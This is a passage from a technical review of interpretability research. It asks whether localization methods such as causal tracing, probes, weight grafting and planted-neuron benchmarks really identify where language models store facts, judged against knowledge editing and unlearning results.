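At layer 6, the correlation between causal tracing effects and edit success was −0.13. Facts that seemed to be stored around layer 6 were, if anything, slightly harder to change there. The minus sign is weak evidence of a real inverse relationship, since the correlation was near zero at most other layers and was −0.006 at layer 6 with the unscaled measures of Meng and colleagues.

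They also fitted regressions that predict the rewrite score from the edited layer, from the tracing effect, or from both:

| Predictor | R² | Average error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Edited layer | 0.947 | 0.02 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 | 0.206 |
| Both | 0.948 | not reported |

R² is the share of the variation in a score that a prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the overall mean)

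R² is 0 for a prediction that always gives the overall mean and 1 for a perfect prediction. The regression on the layer predicts the average score at that layer for every fact, and it accounts for 94.7% of the variation. The tracing effect alone accounts for 1.6%, and adding it to the layer regression raises the total by 0.1 percentage points.

The figure of 0.947 for the choice of layer mainly reflects ROME's failure in the last layer. ROME's edits nearly always succeed in the other eight layers, so most of the variation must come from the gap between those layers and layer 28. A rough calculation supports this. If one layer in nine scored 0 and the rest scored 1, the standard deviation of the scores would be 0.314. The tracing regression explains almost none of the variation, so its root-mean-square error should be about one standard deviation, and it is 0.315.

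The tracing effect adds little even allowing for the fact that nearly every edit succeeds, which leaves little variation for any predictor to explain. It explained only about a fiftieth of the variation that the layer left over, and the result holds for scores with more room to vary. For ROME's paraphrase score, the layer accounts for 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raises this to 30.3%. For a constrained form of fine-tuning at one layer, adding the tracing effect raises R² for the rewrite score from 0.756 to 0.758.

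Another possible objection is that most facts are spread over many layers, so any edit changes part of the stored fact. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, for which at most three other layers had at least half the effect of the strongest layer. Predicting edit success from the edited layer alone gave an R² of 0.927, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.929. They got similar results with zsRE, with GPT-2 XL, with a window of ten layers, with the trace at the subject's last token alone, and with a localization method that sets feed-forward outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

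### Why the averages agreed

Meng and colleagues had reported strong agreement between tracing and edit success, but only between averages. An invented example with three facts and two layers shows how averages can match when individual facts do not:

| | Tracing effect, layer 6 | Tracing effect, layer 28 | Rewrite score, layer 6 | Rewrite score, layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
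| Fact B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Fact C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Always editing layer 6 would work better than editing each fact at the layer where its trace is strongest. Fact C has its strongest trace in layer 28, where the edit fails, and editing it at layer 6 works better than it does for the other two facts. Tracing seems to find the right layer when the results are averaged, since layer 6 has both the stronger traces and the better edits. The averages agree because most of the facts happen to have their strongest trace in a layer that is good for editing any fact.

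ROME can thus work well at its default layer even if the reason given for choosing that layer is wrong.

### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Causal tracing restores a true answer from a noisy input, whereas ROME writes a false answer for a clean one. Perhaps causal tracing results failed to match edit success because these tasks were so different. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four variants of the original editing task, Error Injection, that differ from it in the input, the target or the direction of the change. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", with the true answer "Spain".

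| Task | Subject in the input | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | clean | raise the probability of "Sweden" |
| Tracing Reversal | clean | raise the probability of whatever the model answers when the subject is noisy |
| Fact Erasure | clean | lower the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact Amplification | clean | raise the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact Forcing | noisy | raise the probability of "Spain" |

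Tracing Reversal moves the model from the clean answer to the corrupted one, the reverse of causal tracing. Fact Erasure tests the intuition that a fact's location should matter more for removing it than for overwriting it. Fact Amplification shares causal tracing's goal of getting the true answer but uses a different input. Fact Forcing shares both the goal and the noisy input. It has no practical use and was built only because a relation between tracing and editing should appear there if it appears anywhere.

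They ran each task with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT over five layers, constrained fine-tuning of one layer, and constrained fine-tuning of five layers. The five-layer edits could cover exactly the layers that the trace had restored. In each cell below, the first number is the R² with the edited layer as the only predictor, and the second is the increase in R² from adding the tracing effect.

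| Task | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 0.756 + 0.002 | 0.775 + 0.002 | 0.947 + 0.001 | 0.677 + 0.001 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.067 + 0.000 | 0.751 + 0.001 | 0.294 + 0.015 | 0.212 + 0.006 |
| Fact Erasure | 0.643 + 0.003 | 0.698 + 0.002 | 0.857 + 0.000 | 0.925 + 0.000 |
| Fact Amplification | 0.383 + 0.010 | 0.424 + 0.011 | 0.880 + 0.000 | 0.905 + 0.001 |
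| Fact Forcing | 0.697 + 0.027 | 0.634 + 0.032 | 0.422 + 0.003 | 0.345 + 0.009 |

Causal tracing noticeably helps predict edit success only for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where it explains about 3% more of the variation. This gain is statistically significant but small. Even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues attribute the gain to the noisy input, because the other tasks already vary the target and the direction of the change, and neither made much difference. The editing method evidently matters too, since ROME and MEMIT worked on the same noisy input and gained only 0.003 and 0.009.

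For unlearning, the Fact Erasure row is the most troubling. Knowing where causal tracing places a fact added at most 0.003 to the prediction of how well an edit would suppress it. (These edits only lower the probability of one answer to one prompt, so they don't show whether the information is gone.)

### Whether the result counts against causal tracing

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows which states carry a fact, while editing shows where to intervene, so a mismatch between them does not mean that either is wrong. They also think tracing gave a useful hint about which token to edit, since ROME works best on average at the subject's last token, as the traces had suggested. They add that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence.

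Their explanation for successful edits at layers with weak traces is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They find this puzzling because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and they cite Zhao and colleagues (2021) as showing that layers can't be swapped arbitrarily without great damage. Meng and colleagues cite the same paper as showing that layers can be swapped with little change, in support of their conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. Both may be right if only neighboring layers can be swapped, but that would leave an override across ten layers unexplained.

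The larger problem is that the study had no ground-truth location for any of its 652 facts. ROME changes the answer at eight of the nine layers almost every time, whether or not the fact is stored there. Even a perfect localization method, one that always named the layer holding the fact, would therefore fail to predict where ROME succeeds, and so would a method that picked layers at random. The results can't show which of these two methods causal tracing is closer to.

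The data are therefore compatible with the view that tracing and edit success measure different things, but don't establish it. Tracing might instead be a poor guide to where facts are stored. The paper is not quite consistent on this point. It asks why edits succeed at layers "where the edited fact is not actually stored", which assumes that tracing shows where facts are stored. A few lines later, it treats tracing as showing only which states carry information.

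There is some reason to doubt the traces of individual facts, because their peaks depend on the width of the window. With a window of ten, the value for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, since there are no earlier layers to include, while the value for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Layer 5 has an advantage simply because more layers are restored. As Hase and colleagues narrowed the window, the peaks moved toward the first and last layers. The number of facts that appear to lie outside MEMIT's range therefore depends partly on the window width, but the lack of a relation between tracing and edit success does not.

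The finding does undercut one use of causal tracing: researchers can't rely on a fact's own trace to decide where to edit it.

### Three localization techniques in diffusion language models

The GPT-J result might be specific to causal tracing or to that model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) bears on both possibilities. A masked diffusion model starts with mask tokens in place of the answer and fills them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. Every position can draw on the text on both sides. Park and Jo studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream, alongside ordinary left-to-right models of about the same size. In all of them, the averaged traces showed the familiar site in the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token.

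For the two diffusion models, they added two localization techniques. Gradient attribution multiplies each feed-forward output by the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability to estimate how much that output contributes. Knockout sets the feed-forward outputs in a ten-layer window to zero and measures how far the log-probability falls. They also made MEMIT edits in every window of four neighboring layers, recorded efficacy, and used rank correlations to compare how each measure orders the layers.

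| Measures compared | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution and causal tracing | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Knockout and causal tracing | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Causal tracing and edit efficacy | 0.98 | 0.33 |

In Dream, all three localization scores fall after the early-to-middle layers, but edits still work in much later layers. The localization methods therefore agreed with each other without predicting where edits work. A stronger trace did not mean a better prediction either. Among the facts each model was most confident about, the best restoration recovered 52.6% of the lost probability in Dream and only 31.0% in LLaDA, yet LLaDA's traces matched the edits and Dream's did not.

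The 0.98 for LLaDA is limited support for tracing because it is a correlation between averages. Park and Jo traced one set of facts and edited another, so they could not test whether a fact's trace predicts the success of its own edit. Their windows also overlap, which smooths the curves, and two smooth curves that both start high and end low will have a high rank correlation almost regardless of the cause. The three localization techniques agree closely, so the result is not an artifact of causal tracing's noise, but all three measure the same feed-forward outputs on much the same prompts and could share an error.

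They therefore chose each model's edit layers by testing different ones. The best range was layers 4 to 7 in Dream but 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5, the autoregressive model whose weights were the starting point for Dream's training.

Results from one of their smaller models also cast doubt on using causal tracing to choose which token to edit. In DiffuGPT-m, which has 355 million parameters, restoration worked best at the subject's first token, but edits there had an efficacy of 0.62, compared with 0.91 at the last token.

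### Moving weights instead of activations

Causal tracing can't distinguish a layer that retrieves a fact from one that passes it on, because restoring an activation overwrites whatever earlier layers had written there. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by swapping the weights that act on the residual stream instead of overwriting the stream itself.

They start with two versions of a model, one before and one after fine-tuning on new facts. While the model processes a prompt, they choose for each component c and each token position t which version's weights to use:

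θ_c(t) = the original weights if γ_c(t) = 0, and the fine-tuned weights if γ_c(t) = 1

The researcher sets the switch γ. If the model can complete a new fact with the fine-tuned weights in only a few places, those places are sufficient. If it fails with the fine-tuned weights everywhere else, at least one of those places is necessary.

Nief and colleagues applied this to Gemma, Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-2 XL, after fine-tuning them on 1,000 invented facts about which actors appeared together in a film. They counted an answer as correct if the co-star's name was among the model's five most probable next tokens. When they used the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt, accuracy was nearly as high as when they used them at every position. When they used them everywhere else, accuracy stayed near zero.

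In some cases one of the two positions was enough. The model can add the new information when it reads the actor's name, which Nief and colleagues call enrichment. It can also retrieve the information just before it answers, which they call recall, even when the original weights processed the name and added nothing new to it. In Gemma and Llama 3 they traced recall mainly to the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the model, together with the matrix that writes attention's results into the running vector.

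This complicates Meng and colleagues' account, in which middle layers look up the fact at the subject and attention then copies it to the end. If a model has two routes to the same fact, a method that ranks single layers can describe one correctly and miss the other. Recall was much weaker in GPT-2 XL, the model used for the original traces, so those traces may not generalize well to newer models.

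The method has a firmer starting point than causal tracing, because the new facts must lie somewhere in the difference between two known sets of weights. But it doesn't supply a ground-truth location, because fine-tuning could change weights throughout the model and nobody chose in advance which ones would store the facts. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so "at the last token" refers to a stage in the computation, and only swapping single components narrows down the weights. Nief and colleagues did not test whether edits work better at the places they found. Most of their facts came from templates, and the two routes were weaker, though still present, when they fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films.

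Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, used the same idea to check causal tracing directly. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, on profiles of individuals. Tracing with questions about a pictured person pointed to the feed-forward layers from 7 to 12. They then copied the fine-tuned weights into the original model, one layer at a time from the lowest up, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answers rose. Copying only the feed-forward weights gave about 80% of the gain from copying both feed-forward and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights gave 58%. The largest gains came as they added layers 8 to 15, which overlap well with the layers that tracing pointed to.

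This is better support for causal tracing than a successful edit would be, because the copied weights already held the knowledge. But when Ko and colleagues identified the person by name instead of by picture, causal tracing pointed to layers 0 to 5, which overlap little with the layers it found using pictures. Tracing therefore located the same kind of personal fact in two places, depending on how the question referred to the person, and the results of the weight test matched one of them. The gain for each layer also depends on the order in which the layers are copied, since a layer may contribute only because the layers below it are already in place.

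## Edits at random locations as a control

A random-location control repeats an edit at randomly chosen locations and compares the results with those at the location selected using a localization method. It tests the assumption, usually left unstated, that an edit at the selected location would work only if that location held the information. Hase and colleagues had already found that edits succeed far from where a fact is stored according to causal tracing, but they used existing editing methods at a fixed list of layers. Wang and Veitch chose locations at random and searched for the best possible edit at each one.

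### Truthfulness and 16 attention heads

They test a behavior rather than a single fact, namely whether a model answers truthfully when a common misconception suggests a false answer. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a dataset of 817 such questions with an average of 3.2 truthful and 4.1 false answers each. The model is Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers. Each layer's attention module has 32 heads, smaller units that work in parallel, for a total of 1,024 heads. Each head outputs a vector of 128 numbers, and a matrix maps the outputs of a layer's 32 heads into the running vector.

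Wang and Veitch took the localization method and the first edit from Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), an existing technique for making models more truthful. For each head, ITI trains a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell from the head's output whether the model has just read a truthful or a false answer. The named location consists of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. ITI then shifts the outputs of these heads while the model writes its answer:

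o′ₕ = oₕ + α σₕ uₕ

Here oₕ is the output of head h, and uₕ is the direction from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on truthful ones. The factor σₕ is the standard deviation of the outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength of the edit.

Fine-tuned GPT models judge each answer for truthfulness and informativeness, because a model that always declines to answer is truthful but useless. The main score is the product of the two averages.

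By this score alone, the named heads passed the random-location control. Wang and Veitch drew 16 random sets of 16 heads and applied the same kind of edit to each set at varying strengths. The named heads scored significantly higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and edits at random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. The original ITI experiments had also found that editing all the heads was no better than editing the chosen ones.

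### The best possible edit at a chosen place

ITI computes its shift from a formula, and the formula may suit some heads better than others. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced it with a search. TruthfulQA supplies truthful and false answers to the same question, which is the kind of paired data that developers use to align models with human preferences. This let them borrow an alignment objective called IPO. For a question x with a truthful answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻, it minimizes

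Σ [ ln(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) − 1/(2τ) ]²

where π₀ is the original model's probability for an answer and π is the edited model's. (The paper prints "argmax" in front of the formula, but a squared distance from a target has to be minimized.) The difference between the two logarithms measures how far the edit has shifted the odds toward the truthful answer, and 1/(2τ) is the target for that shift. With τ = 0.1, one of the values they tried, the target is 5, so the odds should rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A finite target gives the search no reason to push further once it gets there, which limits the damage to the rest of the model's behavior.

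They first let the search change the attention output matrices without restricting it to particular heads. The resulting model had a nearly perfect trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness, far better than ITI's. They treat this trade-off as the best any edit could achieve. The result is also evidence against the earlier finding that editing all the heads has no added benefit.

Confining the search to chosen heads took one more step. The search used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a term baᵀ to a matrix W. With rank one, this is the same form of update as ROME's:

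(W + baᵀ)o = Wo + (a·o)b

The vector b goes straight into the running vector, where the contributions of the heads are already mixed, so no part of b belongs to any one head. Wang and Veitch replaced b with Wb, which splits into one part per head:

(a·o)Wb = (a·o)(W₁b₁ + W₂b₂ + … + W₃₂b₃₂)

Setting bₕ to zero for all other heads limits the edit to the chosen ones. The vector bₕ replaces ITI's shift, and a·o, which varies with the input, replaces the fixed strength α.

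The best edit at the 16 named heads was about as effective as aligning the model without restriction, but the same search often did just as well at the random heads that had done very badly with ITI's formula. Without this comparison, the result at the named heads would be about as strong as evidence from editing can get.

Sixteen heads might be enough to control anything, so Wang and Veitch also drew 24 single heads at random and searched for the best edit at each one. The edits at five of these heads matched the fully aligned model, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

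These single-head edits restrict only b to one head, while a still reads the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The edit therefore writes through one head, but its strength can depend on the whole layer. The comparison between named and random heads is still fair, because a was unrestricted in both cases. The claim that one head is enough would be stronger if a had been restricted too.

### Why the hand-made edit favored the named heads

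ITI selects heads whose outputs differ clearly between truthful and false answers, then edits along the direction of that difference. The direction is well defined at a head with a good probe, but at a head with a poor probe, the average outputs for truthful and false answers nearly coincide, and the difference between them may be mostly sampling noise.

A noisy direction makes a very poor edit. In 128 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√128, or 0.09, with any given direction. Even if some shift at a head would make the model truthful, an ITI shift of the same size would typically supply less than a tenth of it if ITI's direction there were random, and the rest would go in irrelevant directions. The first control compared a well-aimed edit at the named heads with what may have been nearly random edits elsewhere.

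Wang and Veitch suggest this only as a possible explanation, but their search supports it. When they used the best edit they could find for each location, editing the named heads no longer produced clearly better answers than editing elsewhere. A random-location control is therefore informative only if the edit suits each location equally well. ROME partly meets this condition because it runs a new search for the wanted output at each layer it edits.

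### How much a successful edit is worth

The results with random heads give a rough measure of how much a successful edit should count. Let H be the hypothesis that a place holds the behavior, and S the observation that an edit there succeeds. By Bayes' rule,

odds of H after S = odds of H before S × P(S | H) / P(S | not H)

The success rate at random places estimates P(S | not H), provided that few of those places hold the behavior. If edits work at almost every random place, this estimate is close to 1. Since P(S | H) cannot exceed 1, the ratio P(S | H) / P(S | not H) is then about 1 at most, and a success at the named place is no evidence that the behavior is held there. The sets of 16 heads come close to this case.

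For single heads the estimated rate is 5 in 24, or 21%, so the ratio could be as high as 4.8. Wang and Veitch conclude that edits by themselves cannot provide evidence for localization. For single heads this is slightly too strong, because a success at one head named in advance would be weak evidence. If exactly one of the 1,024 heads held the behavior and each was equally likely to be that head, a success would raise the odds for a given head from 1 in 1,023 to about 1 in 213. The 21% is very uncertain because it comes from only 24 draws.

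This result shows that researchers can't assume random edits rarely succeed, so they need to measure the success rate for each kind of edit. The result comes from one behavior in one model and doesn't establish the rate for other behaviors or for facts.

### Which senses of localization survive

Wang and Veitch describe weak and strong versions of the claim that truthfulness is localized in these heads. The weakest is that some edit to these heads can change how truthful the model is, which any successful edit shows by definition. The strongest is that only these heads matter for truthfulness, or at least that they are necessary for it. Someone who wanted to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would need the strong version to be true.

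They accept that there may be useful notions of localization between these extremes. They don't list these notions, but they rule out any that a location could satisfy while being no better than a random location. Their experiments suggest two candidates, shown in the middle rows of the table.

| Meaning of "localized here" | Result of the control |
|---|---|
| Some edit here changes the behavior | Survives, but is also true of many random heads |
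| The best edit here beats the best edit at random heads | Fails for written answers; a slight advantage remains in multiple choice |
| A probe can read the information here | Survives, because the control doesn't test it |
| Only an edit here can change the behavior | Fails |

The multiple-choice test compares the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers, without having it write one. A model can give a truthful answer a higher probability than a false one and still write neither, if both are improbable. The named heads still did slightly better than random heads on this test, though by less than with ITI's formula. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows" rather than what it writes, but they caution that this isn't rigorous evidence for localization even in that limited sense.

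All four senses differ from storage. The edits to random heads show that the behavior can change without an edit to the named heads. They don't show whether the unedited model relies on the named heads when it answers. Testing that would require removing the named heads' contribution instead of adding to it.

### Unlearning with a known region

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied the control to weights and facts. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictional authors. A tenth of the dataset was the forget set, and the rest was the retain set.

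Unlearning trades forgetting against retention, so one method can look better than another merely because it stopped at a different point. Lee and colleagues therefore compared whole curves. They measured how much of a known answer a model can still complete, a quantity called extraction strength:

ES = 1 − k / |y|

Here |y| is the length of the answer in tokens, and k is the smallest number of opening tokens that the tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, ES is 0.75. Forgetting is 1 − ES on the forget set, and retention is ES on the retain set. To trace the curve between them, they mixed the weights from before unlearning, θₒ, with the weights after it, θᵤ:

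θ(α) = (1 − α)θₒ + αθᵤ

Each value of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, gives one point on the curve. A larger area under the curve, called AUES, means a better trade-off. Another score, MU95, is TOFU's measure of forgetting at the point where the model's general utility has dropped to 95% of its starting value. It is negative, and values closer to zero are better. Before unlearning, the Llama model had a forgetting score of −20.37 and the OLMo model −21.10.

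Lee and colleagues first tested three existing localization methods. Each method ranked the neurons in the feed-forward layers, and unlearning then changed only the weight vectors of the top 10%. The control changed those of a random 10%.

| Neurons selected by | AUES, Llama | MU95, Llama | AUES, OLMo | MU95, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
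| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random draw came first in every column, although its lead over WAGLE in the first column is smaller than the spread between random draws (0.005). MemFlex and WAGLE may also have been at a disadvantage because they were not designed to rank neurons. When Lee and colleagues ran WAGLE on individual weights, as its designers did, random weights still had a slightly better AUES (0.536 against 0.532) and a clearly better MU95 (−11.40 against −13.54). But that version changes 80% of the weights, so the two selections overlap heavily.

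These results could mean that location is useless for unlearning, or merely that the three methods named the wrong neurons. To separate the two explanations, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge themselves:

1. They fine-tuned all the weights of a model on the retain set. This model never saw the forget set, so it is what perfect unlearning should produce.
2. They chose 10% of all feed-forward neurons at random and trained the model on the forget set, changing only the weight vectors of those neurons.
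3. They made the model unlearn the forget set in two separate runs. One run changed only the planted vectors, as a perfect localization method would recommend. The other changed only a different random 10%, with no planted vectors among them.

The ground-truth location is exact because the model from step 2 differs from the ideal model of step 1 only in the planted vectors. The table gives the AUES for four unlearning methods, averaged over five random seeds. WGA lowers the probability of the forgotten answers, NPO treats them as answers to avoid, DPO trains the model to prefer a version of "I don't know", and RMU disrupts the model's internal states for the forgotten questions.

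| Method | Llama, random region | Llama, planted region | OLMo, random region | OLMo, planted region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The planted region did better in four of the eight comparisons on AUES and in five of the eight on MU95. None of the 16 differences was statistically significant (smallest p = 0.31). Five seeds could miss an advantage, but only a very small one. The largest gap between the two regions in the table is 0.007, while the choice of unlearning method makes a difference of up to 0.2. A further test with NPO on LUME, a set of 2,025 invented personal records, gave 0.482 for the planted region and 0.473 for the random one (p = 0.44).

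### Why the wrong region works as well

Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't require changing one fixed set of parameters, and their data support this. They also suggest that localized unlearning may fail because of "the absence of a uniquely responsible parameter region", but their own experiment is a counterexample. Only one region changed when the model learned the forget set, because everything else was frozen. That region held the knowledge, yet training other regions could suppress it. So the success of edits at random places doesn't mean that a fact is stored everywhere, or that the named place is wrong.

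In the earlier toy layer, an edit to neuron 2 could override a "Seattle" output that came mostly from neuron 1. A real layer adds up the contributions of thousands of neurons, so changes to one group can offset what another group contributes.

Lee and colleagues tested this more directly in the Llama model. They dropped the usual unlearning objectives, which depend only on the model's final output, and trained each feed-forward layer to reproduce the outputs of the same layer in the ideal model. Training a random region brought the layers about as close to those outputs as training the planted region did.

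Even so, only the planted region has a perfect solution. Resetting its vectors to their values from before step 2 restores the ideal model exactly. The four unlearning methods don't search for this solution, since none of them compares the weights with the earlier ones. Editing the random region leaves the planted vectors unchanged, with everything they learned from the forget set, so the other neurons can only offset their effect.

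AUES and MU95 are computed from the model's outputs, so they can't show whether knowledge was removed or just suppressed. Boglioni and colleagues report that unlearning confined to the weights where the knowledge was planted resists attempts to bring it back. The two papers are compatible if location matters little for the trade-off between forgetting and retention but matters much more for how well the forgetting lasts.

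The size of the regions may matter too. Lee and colleagues chose 10% of neurons because that was enough for the model to learn the forget set about as well as with all its weights trainable. A region that large gives training a lot of room to compensate, and a much smaller random region might do worse. They also acknowledge that freezing the rest of the model is artificial, and that the result may not apply to knowledge learned with all weights trainable.

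### Locations that go out of date

A location chosen by a localization method may also do no better than a random one because the model has changed since the location was computed. Methods that locate first and train afterwards compute the location from the weights before training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that location is still correct once training is under way.

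They located tasks by their circuits. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that roughly reproduces what the full model does on a task. A component here is one weight matrix of an attention head or a feed-forward layer. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic, while also training the models to keep their performance on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. They recomputed the circuit during training and measured how far it had moved:

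CD = Σ |I′(i→j) − I(i→j)|

I(i→j) is the effect on the output of intervening on the connection from component i to component j, I′ is the same effect after training, and the sum covers all connections. Circuits changed in every task, even when the model was trained on examples it already answered correctly. Attention usually changed more than the feed-forward layers. On zsRE's factual questions, the distances were 1.20 × 10⁻⁵ for attention and 0.41 × 10⁻⁵ for the feed-forward layers. On induction, the task of continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, they were 1.65 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.84 × 10⁻⁵.

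Some of this movement may be noise. When Chen and colleagues computed the arithmetic circuit from different random samples of the task's data, the rankings of its attention connections had a correlation of only 0.45. Such disagreement would add to the measured distance even if the model had not changed.

Their control doesn't depend on the distance measure. On Mistral-7B, they compared fine-tuning all weights with fine-tuning only the 800 components in the original circuit, and with fine-tuning 800 random components in the same mix of attention and feed-forward matrices. Both restricted versions did better than full fine-tuning, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random components. For arithmetic, they tried nine sizes from 500 to 4,000 components, and accuracy was 0.71 to 0.76 with located components and 0.72 to 0.75 with random ones. The benefit seems to come from changing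 fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

If outdated locations are the reason, up-to-date locations should do better. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, computed the circuit from the fine-tuned model, then returned to the original weights and trained only the components in that circuit. Accuracy improved substantially on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA. This supports their explanation, but it is a preliminary test and not a practical method, since it requires finishing the training before choosing what to train. A testbed could have the same problem. If its builder plants a fact and then trains the whole model further, the fact may no longer be only in the weights where it was planted.

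Chen and colleagues also compared located and random components in unlearning. For WMDP-Bio, a set of biology questions, they measured forgetting as the error rate on those questions and retention as accuracy on OpenBookQA. Located components scored 0.736 on forgetting and 0.457 on retention, while random ones scored 0.716 and 0.441. The gaps were smaller for induction, where located components scored 0.955 on forgetting and 0.367 on retention, and random ones scored 0.952 and 0.359.

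They call the success of localization on factual tasks an "illusion of effectiveness" because it depends on feed-forward circuits that happen to move little during training. But if a circuit has hardly moved, its old location is still roughly right, and we should expect localization to have a real advantage. They acknowledge in their appendix that localization gives meaningful guidance for such tasks. A better reason to doubt the advantage is its size, at most two percentage points in a table without error margins.

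## Planting a sentence in chosen neurons: the INJ benchmark

Lee and colleagues planted knowledge in a known region to test unlearning methods. The INJ benchmark (short for "injection"), by Chang and colleagues, tests localization methods instead. They teach a model one new sentence by training only a small random set of feed-forward neurons, then give a localization method the trained model and the sentence and count how many of those neurons it finds. The score doesn't depend on whether an edit at those neurons would work.

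### Building one planted model

The sentences come from ECBD-2021, a dataset with definitions of 156 things that became widely known in 2021. One definition begins "Gamma variant, also known as lineage P.1". For each sentence, Chang and colleagues take a fresh copy of a pretrained model and proceed as follows:

1. They draw 1% of the weight vectors vᵢ at random from all feed-forward layers together. In a second version of the test they draw 0.1%.
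2. They freeze everything else, including the rows of W that determine when each neuron becomes active.
3. They train the drawn vectors on the sentence until the loss falls below 0.05.

The loss is the ordinary one for language models. For a sentence of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ it is

loss = −1/(n − 1) · Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 2, …, n

A loss of 0.05 means that the model gives each next token a probability of about 95% (as a geometric mean), so it can recite the rest of the sentence from the first token. The models are GPT-2 (124 million parameters), GPT-2 XL, and two open Pythia models (2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). Planting each of 156 sentences in each of the four models at two planting ratios gives 1,248 planted models.

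Each of these choices rules out one way the location could be wrong. The sentences have to be new because a model that already knew one would hold part of it in frozen weights, and a method that pointed there would be penalized for being right. The training text of all four models dates from before 2021, but that doesn't fully guarantee the sentences are new to them. One definition of the Gamma variant mentions "SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes", and a Pythia model, whose training text reaches into 2020, may well be able to continue that before the sentence is planted. Strictly, the planted weights hold only what the model couldn't already predict.

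Freezing the rest makes the location exact in one direction, as it did for Lee and colleagues. If training changes each planted vector from vᵢ to vᵢ + Δvᵢ, a layer with input activations h changes its output by

Σ hᵢΔvᵢ, summed over the planted neurons in that layer

Whatever the model has learned about the sentence must be in these terms.

Choosing the neurons at random keeps the test fair. If the sentence were planted in the neurons that were already most active on it, a method that ranks neurons by activation would score well without detecting any effect of the planting. A random choice doesn't depend on the original model, so any method applied to the model before planting would find the chosen neurons only at chance. Any recall above chance must therefore come from traces that the planting left.

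The loss threshold ensures that the model stores the whole sentence for localization methods to find. Each sentence needs its own model. If a single model held all 156, with 1% of the vectors drawn for each, about 79% of all vectors would hold at least one sentence, and training on a later sentence could damage an earlier one.

The design's weak point is that some of the planted vectors may store nothing. A weight vector in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries, so when 1% of the vectors are planted, training can adjust nearly five million numbers to store one sentence. A planted neuron that stays almost inactive on the sentence contributes almost nothing, because hᵢΔvᵢ is close to zero regardless of how its vector changed. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee every planted vector contributes. Their 0.1% version partly addresses this by leaving fewer spare vectors. The ground-truth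 location therefore includes every neuron where the new sentence is stored, but it may also include some that don't store it.

### Five ways to score a neuron

A localization method in INJ gives every neuron a score A(i) for the sentence and selects the k% with the highest scores in each layer. Several of the methods use the memorization loss, which is the average loss on the part of the sentence to be recited, s₁ to s_T, given the prompt p:

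ℓ = −(1/T) Σ ln P(sₜ | p, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Zero-Out is the brute-force method. It switches off one neuron at a time and records how much worse the model recites the sentence:

A(i) = ℓ(without neuron i) − ℓ

Activations needs only a single run of the model. It multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its weight vector, and averages over the tokens:

A(i) = (1/T) Σ |hᵢ,ₜ| · ‖vᵢ‖

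Integrated Gradients (IG) is the method behind the knowledge neurons discussed earlier. Here it scales all the activations of a layer up together from zero to their normal values, and at each step measures how sensitive the probability of the next token is to neuron i:

IGᵢ(h) = hᵢ ∫ ∂P(αh)/∂hᵢ dα, from α = 0 to α = 1

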